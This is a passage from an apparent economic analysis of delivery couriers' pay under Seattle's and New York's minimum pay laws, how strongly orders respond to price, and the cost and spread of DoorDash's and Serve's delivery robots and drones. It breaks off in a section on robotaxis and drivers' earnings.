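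Couriers might still have been better off if they had earned the same money in less time. An and colleagues found no clear fall in hours, though their estimates are imprecise. Couriers made 0.3 to 0.4 fewer deliveries per hour. On Uber Eats and Grubhub, where the records were more detailed, the unpaid wait between jobs grew by about five minutes, from six or seven before the law. Couriers also drove at least a quarter of a mile farther between jobs, so they weren't simply resting.

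Total deliveries in the Seattle records fell, but newcomers' deliveries grew about as fast, relative to the size of the market, as in the rest of the state. Couriers who had been working before the law accounted for the whole decline, and within three months newcomers were making most of the city's deliveries. Some of the extra pay therefore probably went to newcomers, whom the main comparison leaves out. Occasional couriers who had started before the law may also have gained a little, but the estimated gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

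### The argument over Seattle

The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Seattle’s App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026) uses data from the five largest platforms, covering 92,801 workers over the law's first 18 months. Between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, completed offers rose by 3.2%, to about 203,000 a week. After expenses, and counting time between jobs, couriers averaged $15.98 an hour before tips and $19.98 with them. The office compares the $15.98 with an outside estimate of pay before the law, which was as low as $3.17.

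DoorDash calls the law a failure. Its *Two Years Later* (2026) reports that the company's Seattle couriers earned over 20% less per hour on the app in 2024 than in 2023, and that the average wait between offers had reached about 20 minutes by September 2025, nearly five times as long as two years earlier. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), DoorDash reported 30,000 fewer orders in the law's first few weeks, and Uber Eats orders fell by 30%.

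Most of these figures can be true together. The city's data begin when the law took effect, so the 3.2% growth is probably measured from a level that had already fallen. The office notes that completed offers dropped in the first weeks. Its pay comparison has a similar weakness because the $15.98 excludes tips, which made up nearly half of couriers' earnings before the law and about 14% afterwards. If the $3.17 also excludes tips, the comparison includes the gain in base pay but not the loss in tips.

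City officials object that the Gridwise records come from volunteers who tend to work long hours. GeekWire reports that, by the officials' count, the study covers only about 4% of the workforce. A sample this small could give the wrong total number of orders, but it is less of a problem for findings about regular couriers, whom the study set out to follow and who depend most on the work.

DoorDash's finding that hourly earnings fell is harder to reconcile with An and colleagues' finding that monthly earnings and hours barely changed. The results may differ because DoorDash includes newcomers and counts time on its own app even if the courier is also logged in to Uber Eats. Longer waits give couriers a reason to run two apps at once, and the share who worked for more than one platform in a quarter rose from 11.4% to 14.3% in a year. DoorDash also opposes the law and hasn't released the underlying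 data in the way the city requires platforms to report data.

The two sides also disagree about the fee. In a statement from the Seattle City Council (2024), Councilmember Tammy Morales complained that companies wanted the law repealed but refused to release information justifying their fees. DoorDash said in *Extreme Regulations Lead to Price Increases in Seattle* (2025) that it had operated at a loss in the city in 2024. The Gridwise figures make a loss plausible, since average base pay rose by $7.15 per delivery while the new fee brought in about $5. But they can't show whether DoorDash lost money, because platforms also earn commissions and other fees on each order.

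### New York's minimum pay rate

New York City began enforcing its minimum pay rate for couriers on December 4, 2023, at $17.96 an hour, and the rate has since risen to $22.13. *'Really Precarious'* (Lebowitz, 2026) reports that the rule covers time spent making deliveries and part of the remaining time couriers are signed in. This gives platforms a reason to limit couriers' waiting time, while Seattle's rule does not.

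The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) collects monthly records from the platforms. These weekly averages come from DCWP's *Restaurant Delivery App Data* for the last quarters of 2023 and 2024.

| | Late 2023 | Late 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 2.67 million | 2.72 million | +2% |
| Hours on a trip | 861,000 | 888,000 | +3% |
| Hours waiting, logged in | 1,017,000 | 186,000 | −82% |
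| Couriers making trips | 78,000 | 60,000 | −23% |
| Total earnings, with tips | $22.8 million | $23.9 million | +5% |
| Earnings per hour, with tips | $12.12 | $22.28 | +84% |
| Customer fees per delivery | $5.54 | $7.55 | +36% |
| Tip per delivery | $3.30 | $0.99 | −70% |
| Customer's whole bill | $39.05 | $40.15 | +3% |

Hourly earnings rose by 84%, but couriers as a group took home only 5% more. Nearly all of the hourly gain came from couriers spending less time waiting for little or no pay. The share of working time they spent on trips rose from 46% to 83%, while their total hours on trips hardly changed.

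Waiting probably changed less than the table shows, because the city's data count two hours when a courier is logged in to two apps for one hour. Some of this double counting disappeared when platforms limited log-ins, so the fall in hours looks too large and the early hourly earnings look too low. But the new rule already applied in the last weeks of 2023, so the table doesn't show its whole effect.

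Tips fell because Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the tip option to after checkout when the rule took effect. The average tip on the two apps fell from $3.66 to $0.93 within a week, the transport news site Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports. A later law restored tipping at or before checkout on January 26, 2026. The average tip rose from $1.18 in the four weeks before that date to $2.29 in the four weeks after, according to DCWP's *Delivery App Report* (2026). By July 2026, couriers' total earnings had reached $27.32 an hour.

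The platforms recovered the cost of the pay rate almost exactly through higher fees. Based on the city's totals, courier pay from the platforms rose by about $2.55 per delivery between late 2023 and late 2024. Fees rose by $2.58 per delivery, with customers paying $2.01 and restaurants $0.57. In the break-even formula, this means customers bore about 80% of the change in cost. The increase was much smaller than Seattle's $7.15 per delivery because New York's couriers were making 2.53 deliveries an hour instead of 1.42.

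### Access to work in New York

Before the rule took effect, couriers in New York could log in whenever they liked. Lebowitz reports that the apps then began to schedule shifts, and that they can lock couriers out of scheduling for a time. Seattle's ordinance gives couriers a right to access the platform. That difference may explain much of the contrast between the cities. Newcomers could keep joining in Seattle, and everyone waited longer, while the platforms in New York kept some people out and those who got in were busy most of the time.

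James Parrott, an economist who advised the city on its original study, thinks the loss of flexibility is exaggerated. He told Streetsblog NYC (2025) that average hours per worker had barely changed. The city's figures show a fall from 17.3 to 15.2 hours a week, though double counting could explain some of it. But the average covers only people who still had work, so it doesn't show how many others wanted to log in and couldn't. Some couriers told Streetsblog USA (2024) that confusing scheduling rules kept them from reaching the minimum.

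*From Pickup Game to Starting Lineup* (Harger, 2026), a paper from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, compares the change to a pickup game that turned into a team with a starting lineup. It has a section on who benefits and who faces reduced access. Streetsblog NYC (2026) quotes a critic who says the companies were irresponsible to attract too many couriers. The article also notes that Harger's graph shows the workforce growing again in the first half of 2025. Worker advocates argue that the threat of losing their accounts pushes couriers to ride dangerously to complete enough deliveries.

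Higher hourly pay hasn't made the work secure. City commissioner Sam Levine told Lebowitz that the jobs remain dangerous and unpredictable. Couriers have complained to the city about losing their accounts with no real explanation, including one who lost access after a car hit him and he went to the hospital. A law due to take effect in January 2027 will require platforms to give reasons, notice and an appeal before permanently barring a courier, but it still allows temporary lockouts.

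DoorDash argues that the rules make delivery more expensive. Its *Changes to Fees for NYC Consumers* (2026) announced a further fee increase of up to 50 cents per order and said that many of its New York couriers averaged over $30 an hour while on a delivery. Even so, DCWP counted a record 3.3 million orders a week in 2026, about 700,000 more than in December 2023. These figures include no comparison city, so they don't show how many orders New Yorkers would have placed at lower prices.

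### How strongly orders respond to price

Neither An and colleagues nor the Seattle office calculated a price elasticity for delivery, but the Seattle figures can be used to estimate one roughly. The typical American order described earlier had $5.74 in fees and a total of $34.93. An extra $4.99 raises the fees by 87% but the whole bill by only 14%, so the same fall in orders gives an elasticity about six times as large when measured against the bill as when measured against the fees.

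DoorDash's comparison of Seattle with other cities can be used to estimate the fall in orders. From January 2023 to January 2025, its average sales per store grew by about 5% in Seattle but by over 20% in Denver, 30% in San Francisco and 40% in Portland. If Seattle's sales would otherwise have grown as fast as those in one of these cities, they were about 12 to 25% lower than they would have been. The table also includes the 30% fall in Uber Eats orders and a ride-hailing estimate from Koustas, Parrott and Reich (2020), who studied New York's pay floor for drivers. According to An and colleagues, that study found an elasticity of 0.68 with respect to the fare.

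| Evidence | Fall in orders or sales | Elasticity, fees only | Elasticity, whole bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash in Seattle, against three cities | 12 to 25% | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Uber Eats in Seattle, first weeks | 30% | 0.35 | 2.1 |
| Ride-hailing in New York | | 0.68 (fare) | 4.1, if food customers respond to fees as riders do to fares |

None of these estimates is good on its own. DoorDash chose the comparison cities and measured from a year before the law, so part of the gap may predate it. The company also raised some Seattle fees again in August 2024, so the price rise was larger than $4.99 for some customers and the true elasticity is smaller than estimated. The Uber Eats figure has no comparison city and covers only the first weeks, when some customers may have stayed away out of surprise or annoyance. The ride-hailing estimate is the most careful of the three, but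 demand for rides may respond less to price than demand for delivery, because someone who needs to get home has fewer alternatives than someone who could cook.

The elasticities also depend on whether customers think of the tip as part of the price. Only about half of the deliveries in An and colleagues' sample came under the law, so their results imply that the average tip on a Seattle delivery fell by roughly $3. If customers do count the tip, the bill rose by only about $2, and the Seattle elasticities would be two and a half times as high, or as much as 5.3 for Uber Eats.

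New York provides some evidence against treating tips this way. When tipping returned to checkout in 2026, the average tip rose by $1.11, or almost 3% of a $40 bill. With an elasticity of 2, a fee increase of that size would have cut orders by 5 or 6%. DCWP saw no discernible effect on demand, though without a comparison city it could have missed a small fall. Still, it makes sense that people would mind less about a tip they choose than about a fee they can't avoid.

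New York's figures are less useful for measuring how customers respond to fees, because customers' total bills rose only 3% between late 2023 and late 2024. With an elasticity of 2, that increase would reduce orders by about 6%, which ordinary growth could easily have hidden.

The estimates are rough, but all are well below the elasticity at which automation would raise demand for couriers. In the main example of the break-even formula, where machines carry 20% of orders at half the cost, the elasticity with respect to the bill must exceed 9.4. The highest Seattle estimate is 5.3.

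### What happens to hourly earnings

Uber has changed drivers' pay per trip many times, and Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023) studied the results in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*. According to An and colleagues' summary, higher pay per trip attracted more drivers, who then waited longer for passengers. The longer waits fully offset the higher pay, so hourly earnings stayed the same.

Suppose drivers earn $10 a trip and make two trips an hour. If Uber raises their pay to $11 a trip, they earn $22 an hour, and more people start driving. New drivers keep joining until each driver makes about 1.8 trips an hour and earns $20 again. Much the same happened to Seattle's couriers, whose gain in monthly earnings disappeared after about a month.

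In a simple model by An and colleagues, a minimum payment per delivery raises couriers' earnings only if something limits how many people can join and demand for couriers falls by less than 1% for each 1% rise in their pay. Either condition could have failed in Seattle, but the growing share of newcomers suggests that free entry was an important reason for the results there. In New York, the platforms limited entry themselves, and the gain in hourly pay has lasted.

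New York's earlier rule for ride-hailing gave companies a direct incentive to have fewer idle drivers (Li, Tavafoghi and colleagues, 2019, *Regulating TNCs*). It calculated the required pay by dividing per-mile and per-minute rates by the company's utilization, the share of time its drivers were busy. For a 30-minute, 7.5-mile trip, a company had to pay the driver $23 if its drivers were busy 58% of the time, but only about $19 if they were busy 70% of the time.

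In Li and colleagues' model, a pay floor leads the platform to take on more drivers. Passengers wait less, and the total cost of a ride, including the wait, falls. This is possible because the platform had been using its market power to hold down pay, which kept some drivers away. Once it has to pay more anyway, it does best by serving more passengers, though its profits still shrink. In Seattle, more couriers also joined, but customers paid more and total deliveries in the Gridwise records fell.

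Lyft's experience in Los Angeles is closer to the model. In February 2024, Lyft guaranteed its drivers at least 70% of what riders paid each week, after outside fees, and began showing them how it divided each fare. It introduced the change in some markets three months before others. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) uses records of about 47 million rides to compare drivers in Los Angeles with drivers in two neighboring markets that didn't have the change yet. The change increased the hours drivers worked for Lyft by 8.6% to 33.3%, depending on the method. Drivers also completed more trips and earned more per hour, partly because better service attracted more riders.

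This may not contradict the Uber result. The Lyft study covers only a few months at one company, and its early results suggest that many of the extra hours came from drivers who also worked for competitors. If Lyft drew drivers and riders away from Uber, the average driver in the city might have gained much less. The guarantee also didn't require a higher fare. A sidewalk robot that took over some of the drivers' trips would give them neither advantage.

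If couriers come and go as easily as the Uber and Seattle results suggest, losing work to machines would lower total courier hours and regular couriers' monthly income more than it lowered hourly pay, as in the earlier free-entry example.

### From price rises to price cuts

Nearly all this evidence comes from price increases, but machines would mostly lower prices, and people may react differently to a price cut. A new $4.99 charge with its own line on the bill is easy to notice, and DoorDash named its charge a "regulatory response fee". An and colleagues think that platforms may have chosen some of their changes partly to turn customers and couriers against the law. If so, orders may have fallen more than after an ordinary price increase. A robot that saves $4 on some deliveries might lower the average bill by less than a dollar, which many customers wouldn't notice.

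New York's platforms passed on almost all of the higher courier pay, but they don't have to pass on savings from robots, and they may not. DoorDash offered to drop its Seattle fee if the council cut the minimum to $19.97 per active hour, according to its *Seattle Council’s Inaction is Devastating to Seattle Businesses, Dashers and Consumers*. But it made that offer during a political fight, and a company that has bought its own robots wouldn't face that pressure.

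The strongest reason to expect a larger response is that habits take time to change, and the Seattle study ended six months after the law took effect. Over several years of cheap delivery, people might cook less, restaurants might open delivery-only kitchens, and customers might get used to ordering a single coffee. Such changes would not have had time to develop or reverse in these data. Seattle and New York are also expensive cities where many people already order in, so customers in a poorer suburb might respond more to a lower price.

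The two laws changed the service as well as the price. With more couriers waiting in Seattle, some customers probably got their food sooner, which may have kept a few of them from leaving. Over a longer period, higher courier pay could also give platforms more reason to buy machines, and the effect on couriers' work wouldn't show up in a study of the first six months.

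## Delivery robots and drones in service

Robots and drones probably carried far less than 1% of DoorDash's orders in late 2026. The share was much larger in a few suburbs, where couriers would be the first to notice a loss of work. The companies publish fleet sizes and revenue but rarely reveal how many orders their machines deliver or what each delivery costs, so outsiders have to estimate both.

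### DoorDash's total orders

DoorDash completed 993 million orders in the third quarter of 2026, or about 10.8 million a day. Rijo explains that this total includes orders that customers place through restaurants' own channels using DoorDash's software. Stanley Tang, the co-founder who runs the company's robotics unit, put the number at 9 million deliveries a day in Upstarts Media's *Robots! Drones! How DoorDash Is Building In Autonomous Delivery*, but he was speaking earlier in the year and may have left out orders that customers collect themselves.

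Much of DoorDash's 28% growth in orders over a year came from buying Deliveroo, so not all of it was new work for couriers. In the second quarter, orders grew by 27% with Deliveroo and 17% without it, according to Pulse 2.0's *DoorDash*. Those percentages imply that Deliveroo contributed about 76 million orders. If it contributed about as many in the third quarter, DoorDash's other orders grew by about 18%.

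DoorDash completed 903 million orders in the last quarter of 2025, the first to include Deliveroo. Three quarters later it completed 993 million, 10% more, which is an annual pace of 13 or 14%. This comparison is rough because it mixes different seasons, but it also gives a growth rate well below 28%.

Deliveroo's couriers were already carrying its orders before the sale, so the purchase created no work for them. This matters when growth is supposed to make up for automation. In the earlier example, 28% growth more than replaced the orders that couriers lost to machines, but 18% growth would leave them with about 994 of their original 1,000 orders.

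### Dot in Arizona

DoorDash's road robot, Dot, began delivering in the Phoenix suburbs of Tempe and Mesa in the fall of 2025. It now also delivers in Fremont, California, according to Chain Store Age. In August 2026, DoorDash expected Dot to carry a high-single-digit percentage of orders (roughly 7 to 9%) in its largest test market by the end of the year, Pulse 2.0 reports. That market is almost certainly greater Phoenix or part of it. DoorDash also said that it had more robots in operation and that each was making more deliveries a day, but it gave no figures for either.

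The trade site Mugglehead put Dot's deliveries in Arizona in the hundreds, apparently in early 2026. DoorDash gave a better clue to the number that September, when a representative told a Salt Lake City advisory board that couriers' cars would have burned 11,252 gallons of gas doing the work Dot had done in Arizona so far, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Robot in your bike lane?* (2026).

If those cars get 25 miles to the gallon, Dot had saved about 281,000 miles of driving. That is about 70,000 deliveries at four miles each, or 140,000 at two miles each. Over a year, this averages about 190 to 390 deliveries a day, though most of them probably came in the later months, when DoorDash had more robots.

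One way to estimate what an 8% share would require is to assume that DoorDash's 9 million daily deliveries are spread evenly across the US population. This somewhat overstates US deliveries, because some of the 9 million are in other countries.

| If the test market is | Deliveries per day | Dot's deliveries at 8% | Dot's share of all DoorDash orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe and Mesa (about 700,000 people) | 18,500 | 1,500 | 0.01% |
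| Greater Phoenix (about 5 million people) | 132,000 | 10,600 | 0.1% |

The fuel figure fits the smaller market better. Dot could plausibly go from a few hundred deliveries a day to 1,500 in a few months, but reaching 10,600 would take extraordinary growth. DoorDash may be counting only a small area, perhaps the one Dot can reach.

Either way, Dot would carry at most about one in a thousand of all DoorDash's orders, because an 8% local share would apply to only a small part of the company's orders. To carry 1% of all orders at the same local share, Dot would have to operate in places that produce an eighth of them. Couriers in Mesa could lose one order in twelve without any visible change in national statistics.

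### Serve's sidewalk robots

Serve Robotics, which Uber spun off in 2021, delivers for Uber Eats and DoorDash. It publishes more detail than most of its competitors need to, because it is a listed company with little other business. These figures are from the second quarter of 2026 (Serve Robotics, 2026).

| Serve, April to June 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Robots deployed since 2021 | More than 2,000 |
| Robots making deliveries on an average day | 792 |
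| Hours that robots were available per day | 9,809 |
| Revenue | $3.2 million |
| Direct cost of earning that revenue | $12.0 million |
| Net loss | $64.1 million |

Serve's 792 active robots include indoor robots in hospitals, so fewer than two in five of its deployed robots were delivering on an average day. The number of active robots had also fallen from 812 in the previous quarter. Fleet size is therefore a poor guide to how much work robots are taking from couriers.

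Serve's results don't include a count of deliveries, but we can estimate an upper limit from the hours its robots were available. If every robot had made two deliveries per available hour, which is faster than the average courier, the fleet would have made about 19,600 a day. That is less than 0.2% of DoorDash's orders, and some of the robots' deliveries were for Uber Eats.

The real number was probably much smaller. Serve earned $2.3 million from what it calls fleet services. Nearly half of its food delivery revenue came from companies that pay to advertise on the robots. Even if all the fleet revenue came from food delivery, at most about $1.2 million was payment for deliveries, or roughly $13,000 a day. If Serve received $5.20 per delivery, which is what a platform typically pays an American courier before tips, its robots made about 2,400 deliveries a day. At half that price, they made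 about 4,900, or six per active robot.

### What a robot delivery costs

Serve's direct costs were about $132,000 a day, or $13.46 for each hour that a robot was available. That is close to the $14.66 an hour that couriers averaged in the Gridwise records. *How Can You Become A DoorDash Driver* (Frank, 2026) gives a range of $13 to $27 an hour for courier earnings. But nearly half of a courier's earnings come from customers' tips, so the platform spends only about $8 an hour on the average courier, and couriers also bring their own vehicles.

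The cost per delivery depends on how busy the robots are.

| Deliveries per available hour | Direct cost per delivery |
|---|---|
| 0.25 (about 2,400 a day) | $54 |
| 0.5 (about 4,900 a day) | $27 |
| 1.6 (the average courier's pace) | $8.40 |
| 2.6 | $5.20 |

The first two rows match the estimates from Serve's revenue. They are too high for food delivery alone, because the direct costs also cover hospital robots and software services. But even if half the costs belonged to those businesses, a food delivery would still cost $13 to $27. The estimates leave out research, management and what Serve lists separately as operations, which cost another $7.9 million in the quarter.

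The Manhattan model by Yang and colleagues estimated the cost at $0.45 to $1.41, excluding wages for people who load, supervise or rescue the robots. Serve's accounts suggest how much these wages and idle robots can add. A sidewalk robot at walking pace needs about half an hour to deliver a mile away and return, plus time at both doors. It could hardly make 2.6 deliveries an hour, so to match the cost of a courier, Serve has to reduce the hourly cost of its robots as well as keep them busier.

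Serve could greatly reduce its cost per delivery by using its whole fleet. If it could run 2,000 robots for the same direct cost, each hour a robot was available would cost about $5.30, and at 1.5 deliveries an hour, each delivery would cost about $3.60. Direct costs would surely rise with more robots in use, but probably not in proportion, since some of those costs are fixed. In Miami, the company is trying to save money by dispatching and maintaining robots from existing parking facilities, according to 中财网's *Serve Robotics携手Grubhub拓展机器人配送* (2026).

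For now, robot deliveries may be cheap for a platform but lose money for the robot company. Serve can charge a platform less than a courier costs because investors and advertisers pay the rest. At the end of June it had $240 million in cash and securities. Running the business had used about $85 million in the first half of the year, and at that pace the money would last about 17 months. The advertising income, which couriers don't have, could last longer. A robot that earns enough from ads could compete with couriers even if each delivery costs more.

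### A platform that wanted fewer robot deliveries

Robots can also lose orders to couriers. In March 2026, Serve Robotics (2026) expected revenue of about $26 million for the year, with robots in 20 cities across six metropolitan areas. By August it had cut the forecast to $9 to $10 million because Uber Eats was sending it fewer orders than expected. Uber also sold its remaining shares in Serve. 中财网 reports that the two companies had disagreed about how to run the service and use the robots. Serve's chief executive blamed the lower forecast on the change in its relationship with Uber and said demand had not weakened.

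Serve's revenue from DoorDash grew by nearly 50% from the first quarter to the second, which supports that explanation. Serve also signed an agreement with Grubhub covering nearly 200 restaurants in Los Angeles and 100 in Chicago. But its total revenue then fell to about $2.83 million in the third quarter, according to *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ:SERV) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.02 EPS* (Sanders, 2026). Revenue for the first three quarters was about $9.05 million, so the August forecast leaves less than $1 million for the fourth.

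Other platforms are still adding robots. Deliveroo chose Coco Robotics, which also supplies DoorDash in the United States, as its exclusive partner for UK robot deliveries, according to dpa-AFX's *DoorDash's Unit Deliveroo Partners With Coco Robotics For UK Robot Rollout* (2026). The announcement came in October 2026, so it is too early for British riders to have felt much effect.

### Drones

DoorDash started with other companies' drones. Its partners include the Israeli company Flytrex, the Irish company Manna, and Wing, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. In September 2026, DoorDash unveiled its own six-propeller drone for pilot deliveries in Northern California. Muller (2026) reports in *DoorDash expands menu of delivery options with custom-built drone* that about 80% of the company's American restaurant orders are small and light enough for this drone.

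The 80% figure leaves out distance and weather, which Muller notes will rule out more orders, so it is not a forecast of the share that machines will deliver. If half of the light orders are within range and the weather allows flights 90% of the time, only 36% of all orders qualify. Excluding customers with nowhere to receive a package from the air would reduce that share further.

Speed is the drone's main advantage. In DoorDash's first tests, flights averaged less than five minutes. Harrison Shih, who runs the drone service, thinks this will lead people to order more often, such as when they are missing a side of ranch dressing or fries. Couriers would lose little work to such orders, because few people would pay for a separate car delivery of a cup of sauce. They would gain work only if the same customers also ordered more of the things that couriers carry.

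### Where the machines can go

Tang told Upstarts Media that drones suit remote and rural places and Dot suits denser suburbs. DoorDash doesn't have a good option yet for crowded cities like New York. Yang and colleagues' model would suggest the reverse, since it predicts lower costs per order where orders are close together. In practice, tall buildings and busy sidewalks seem to outweigh the shorter distances. Tang added that most of DoorDash's business is in the suburbs, so couriers in New York are less likely to lose work to Dot than most of the company's American couriers.

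Distance still limits Dot, though less than it limits sidewalk robots. A DoorDash manager told the Salt Lake City board that Dot's best trips are under four miles. According to Mugglehead, one city's rules allow Dot to travel at 20 mph in bike lanes but only 5 mph on sidewalks, and keep it within 13 miles of downtown. A four-mile trip would take 12 minutes at 20 mph, Dot's top speed, and 48 minutes at 5 mph. Dot could therefore be too slow to serve a neighborhood without bike lanes or quiet roads, even if it is close to the restaurants.

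Weight is rarely a problem for Dot, which carries up to 30 pounds and fits six large pizza boxes. DoorDash has still sent more than 20,000 of its scales to restaurants and shops, and it realized that their data could help it plan for robots as well as drones.

Snow and heavy rain are harder for delivery robots. DoorDash is driving Dot through winter weather in Salt Lake City, without taking orders, to learn whether it can do so safely. The company says it wants to operate on more of the days when people need delivery most. Until it can, couriers keep the work in bad weather, when customers are reluctant to go out and some couriers would rather stay home. If Dot becomes able to handle snow, couriers could lose work on some of the busiest days of the year.

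Getting permission also takes time. DoorDash and the city of Fremont talked for months before agreeing in March 2026 on a plan to introduce Dot in steps, according to DoorDash (2026). DoorDash's drones needed a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration.

### Loading, rescues and breakdowns

Food also has to get from the kitchen into the robot or drone. DoorDash considers this handoff harder than building the aircraft, because a drone or robot has to fit into a busy restaurant's routine. Restaurant staff usually load DoorDash's Dot robot, at no direct cost to the company. But Gil (2026) reports in *DoorDash Sends Drivers to Restaurants Just to Load Food Into Delivery Robots* that DoorDash has also paid couriers in the Phoenix area about $5 to do it. One courier in Mesa drove about two miles to a restaurant, collected the order, put it in the robot and photographed each step. She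 said the job took about five minutes.

At that price, loading a robot costs nearly as much as the $5.20 that a platform typically pays a courier for a whole delivery. DoorDash would save about 20 cents per order before paying for the robot. The company described the offers as a limited pilot for busy periods, and it may accept a loss on a few orders to learn how restaurants cope. But it couldn't reduce its costs if it loaded every order this way.

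Remote help and breakdowns could have a similar effect. Suppose it costs $20 to send someone to free a stuck robot. This would add 40 cents to the average cost of a delivery if one in 50 needed a rescue, and $2 if one in ten did. Neither Serve's quarterly results nor DoorDash's statements about Dot include a rate of rescues, breakdowns or remote interventions, so nobody outside the companies can say how close the robots are to working cheaply.

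Rare problems also become common on a large platform. Tang pointed out that at 9 million deliveries a day, a one-in-a-million event happens eight or nine times. DoorDash has had to train Dot to handle parked cars and roaming dogs, and to reach a doorbell. A courier handles most of these without training from the company.

### Do machines take the trips that couriers dislike?

Anna Powell, a DoorDash government relations manager, told the Salt Lake City board that Dot would take orders that couriers normally decline and free them for larger, better-paid ones. If that were true of most orders, machines could spread without hurting couriers much, but there are three reasons to doubt it.

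First, couriers object mainly to bad pay, and short trips often pay well for the time they take. An order suited to a robot might take a courier 12 minutes. With the minimum base pay of $2 and an average tip of $4.19, the courier would earn about $31 per active hour, more than the average of about $25. Without a tip, the rate would be only $10 an hour, and many couriers would decline the order.

Long trips with small tips are a common complaint. The Daily Dot's *DoorDash Driver Calls Out Customers Who Tip Just $1 or $2* (2026) describes a courier's anger about such tips on eight-mile deliveries. This is only one courier's account, but a rough calculation supports the complaint. If an eight-mile trip takes 30 minutes and pays $6 plus a $2 tip, the courier earns $16 per active hour and may have to drive back unpaid. DoorDash's robot, Dot, can't help much with these trips because they are twice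 as long as the ones that suit it best.

According to Muller, DoorDash's software chooses between couriers, robots and drones by weighing factors such as distance, weight, weather and traffic. Tips aren't among the factors she lists, which suggests that DoorDash doesn't reserve short orders with poor tips for Dot, though it could. DoorDash also refunds the tip to the customer when Dot makes the delivery, which it would seldom need to do if Dot took only orders without tips. When a well-tipped order goes to Dot, couriers lose both the base pay and the tip.

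Second, another courier might have accepted an order that the first one declined, because they were closer or had been waiting longer. DoorDash presumably also has to raise the base pay when couriers keep declining an order, so using a robot may save it that extra money.

Third, taking small orders away from couriers doesn't create more large ones. It helps couriers only when they are too busy to accept the large orders that already exist. That may happen at dinnertime, but the average American courier in the Gridwise data spends about 25 minutes of every hour waiting, and a courier who is waiting is better off with a small order than with none.

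The claim is more believable for drones in rural areas, where an order may be far from any courier and the drive back is long. DoorDash could settle whether it is true of Dot in the suburbs by publishing how many of the robot's orders it first offered to couriers, how many couriers declined each one, and how much it offered to pay them.

### Couriers' work where machines deliver

No published study appears to compare couriers' orders, hours or earnings in areas with and without delivery robots or drones. The closest thing is a calculation using the break-even formula.

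Suppose Dot carries 8% of the orders in a test market and DoorDash doesn't lower its fees. Customers still save money on those orders because they get back their tips, which average about 12% of the typical bill. With an elasticity of 2 with respect to the whole bill, total orders rise by about 2%, and couriers carry about 6% fewer orders than they would have without Dot. Even with an elasticity of 5.3, the highest of the Seattle estimates, couriers carry about 3% fewer.

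Customers may respond less than this. They don't know when they order that a refund is coming, and New Yorkers hardly seemed to change their orders when tips rose. If customers don't respond at all, couriers lose 8%. But if half of Dot's orders were ones no courier would have carried, the loss is only about 4%.

Each of these losses is smaller than a year's growth in orders. If orders in the test market grew by 18%, as DoorDash's orders excluding Deliveroo probably did, couriers there would still carry about 9 to 14% more orders than a year earlier.

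A real measurement would need weekly records for each neighborhood, starting several months before the machines arrive. They should include:

- orders that couriers carried, and orders that machines carried
- couriers' time online and time on a job
- base pay and tips per order
- the number of couriers who were active, including those who stopped

Researchers could then compare neighborhoods inside Dot's service area with similar ones just outside it, much as An and colleagues compared Seattle with the rest of Washington State. But couriers who lose orders in Mesa may drive to the next suburb to find work and reduce earnings there too. The comparison would then understate the harm, so it should also include places too far for those couriers to drive to.

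Small effects take a lot of data to detect. The Seattle study followed 377 regular couriers in the city and found a 26% fall in deliveries. Detecting a fall a quarter as large with the same confidence would take about 16 times as many couriers, or roughly 6,000. DoorDash has 70,000 active couriers in Utah, but most of them probably work only occasionally. Only the platforms are likely to have enough records to detect such a small effect in a single test market.

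DoorDash could also run an experiment by introducing Dot in randomly chosen neighborhoods, keeping it out of others for six months, and comparing what happens to couriers in each. Switching the robots on and off for a few hours at a time would be easier, but it would miss couriers who give up because they are waiting longer. Dot isn't taking orders in Salt Lake City yet, so there is still time to record what couriers' work looks like without it.

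Los Angeles may offer a test of the opposite case, in which a platform loses its robots. Serve has 500 robots in 40 neighborhoods there, and its contract with Uber Eats runs until early 2027. If the contract ends and the robots don't move to other platforms, Uber Eats couriers in those neighborhoods should get some orders back. But the average neighborhood has only about 12 robots. At the estimated rate of three to six deliveries each per day, they carry fewer than 80 orders a day in total, so researchers would need detailed records to notice the change.

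## Driver earnings where robotaxis operate

Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, are the closest comparison for delivery machines. Both compete with gig workers on some of the same platforms, and some people do both kinds of work. In Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi gave a combined count of 9.4 million drivers and couriers, and the company encourages people to take several kinds of gig.

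Robotaxis are also further along than delivery robots, at least in a few cities. Only about 8,000 were in commercial service worldwide after the fleet doubled in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency count cited in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026). In Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Khosrowshahi said driverless vehicles made less than 0.5% of the company's trips. But *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that the research firm YipitData estimated robotaxis' share of ride-hailing spending at 15% in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. Those shares are about twice the share of orders that DoorDash expects Dot to reach in its largest test market.

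Drivers' hourly pay fell in most cities with robotaxis in 2025, while it rose slightly nationwide. It is unclear how much of the decline robotaxis caused, because the platforms were changing fees and bonuses at the same time.

### Gridwise's pay records

Gridwise tracks both ride-hailing drivers and couriers. It measures the change from the same period in an earlier year, then compares the change in each robotaxi city with the national change. The Rideshare Guy reported the results for July 2025 in *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* and those for the last quarter of 2025 in *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare*.

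| Change from a year earlier | Hourly pay, July 2025 | Utilization, July 2025 | Hourly pay, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −3.1% | −1.7% |
| Austin | −5.3% | +1.3% | No fall |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −8.6% | −3.7% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | +1.4% | −0.4% |
| Atlanta | | | No fall |
| United States | +1.0% | −2.9% | +1.8% |

Hourly pay in the four cities trailed the national trend by 5 to 8 percentage points in July. By late 2025 the gap was 2 to 6 points in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix.

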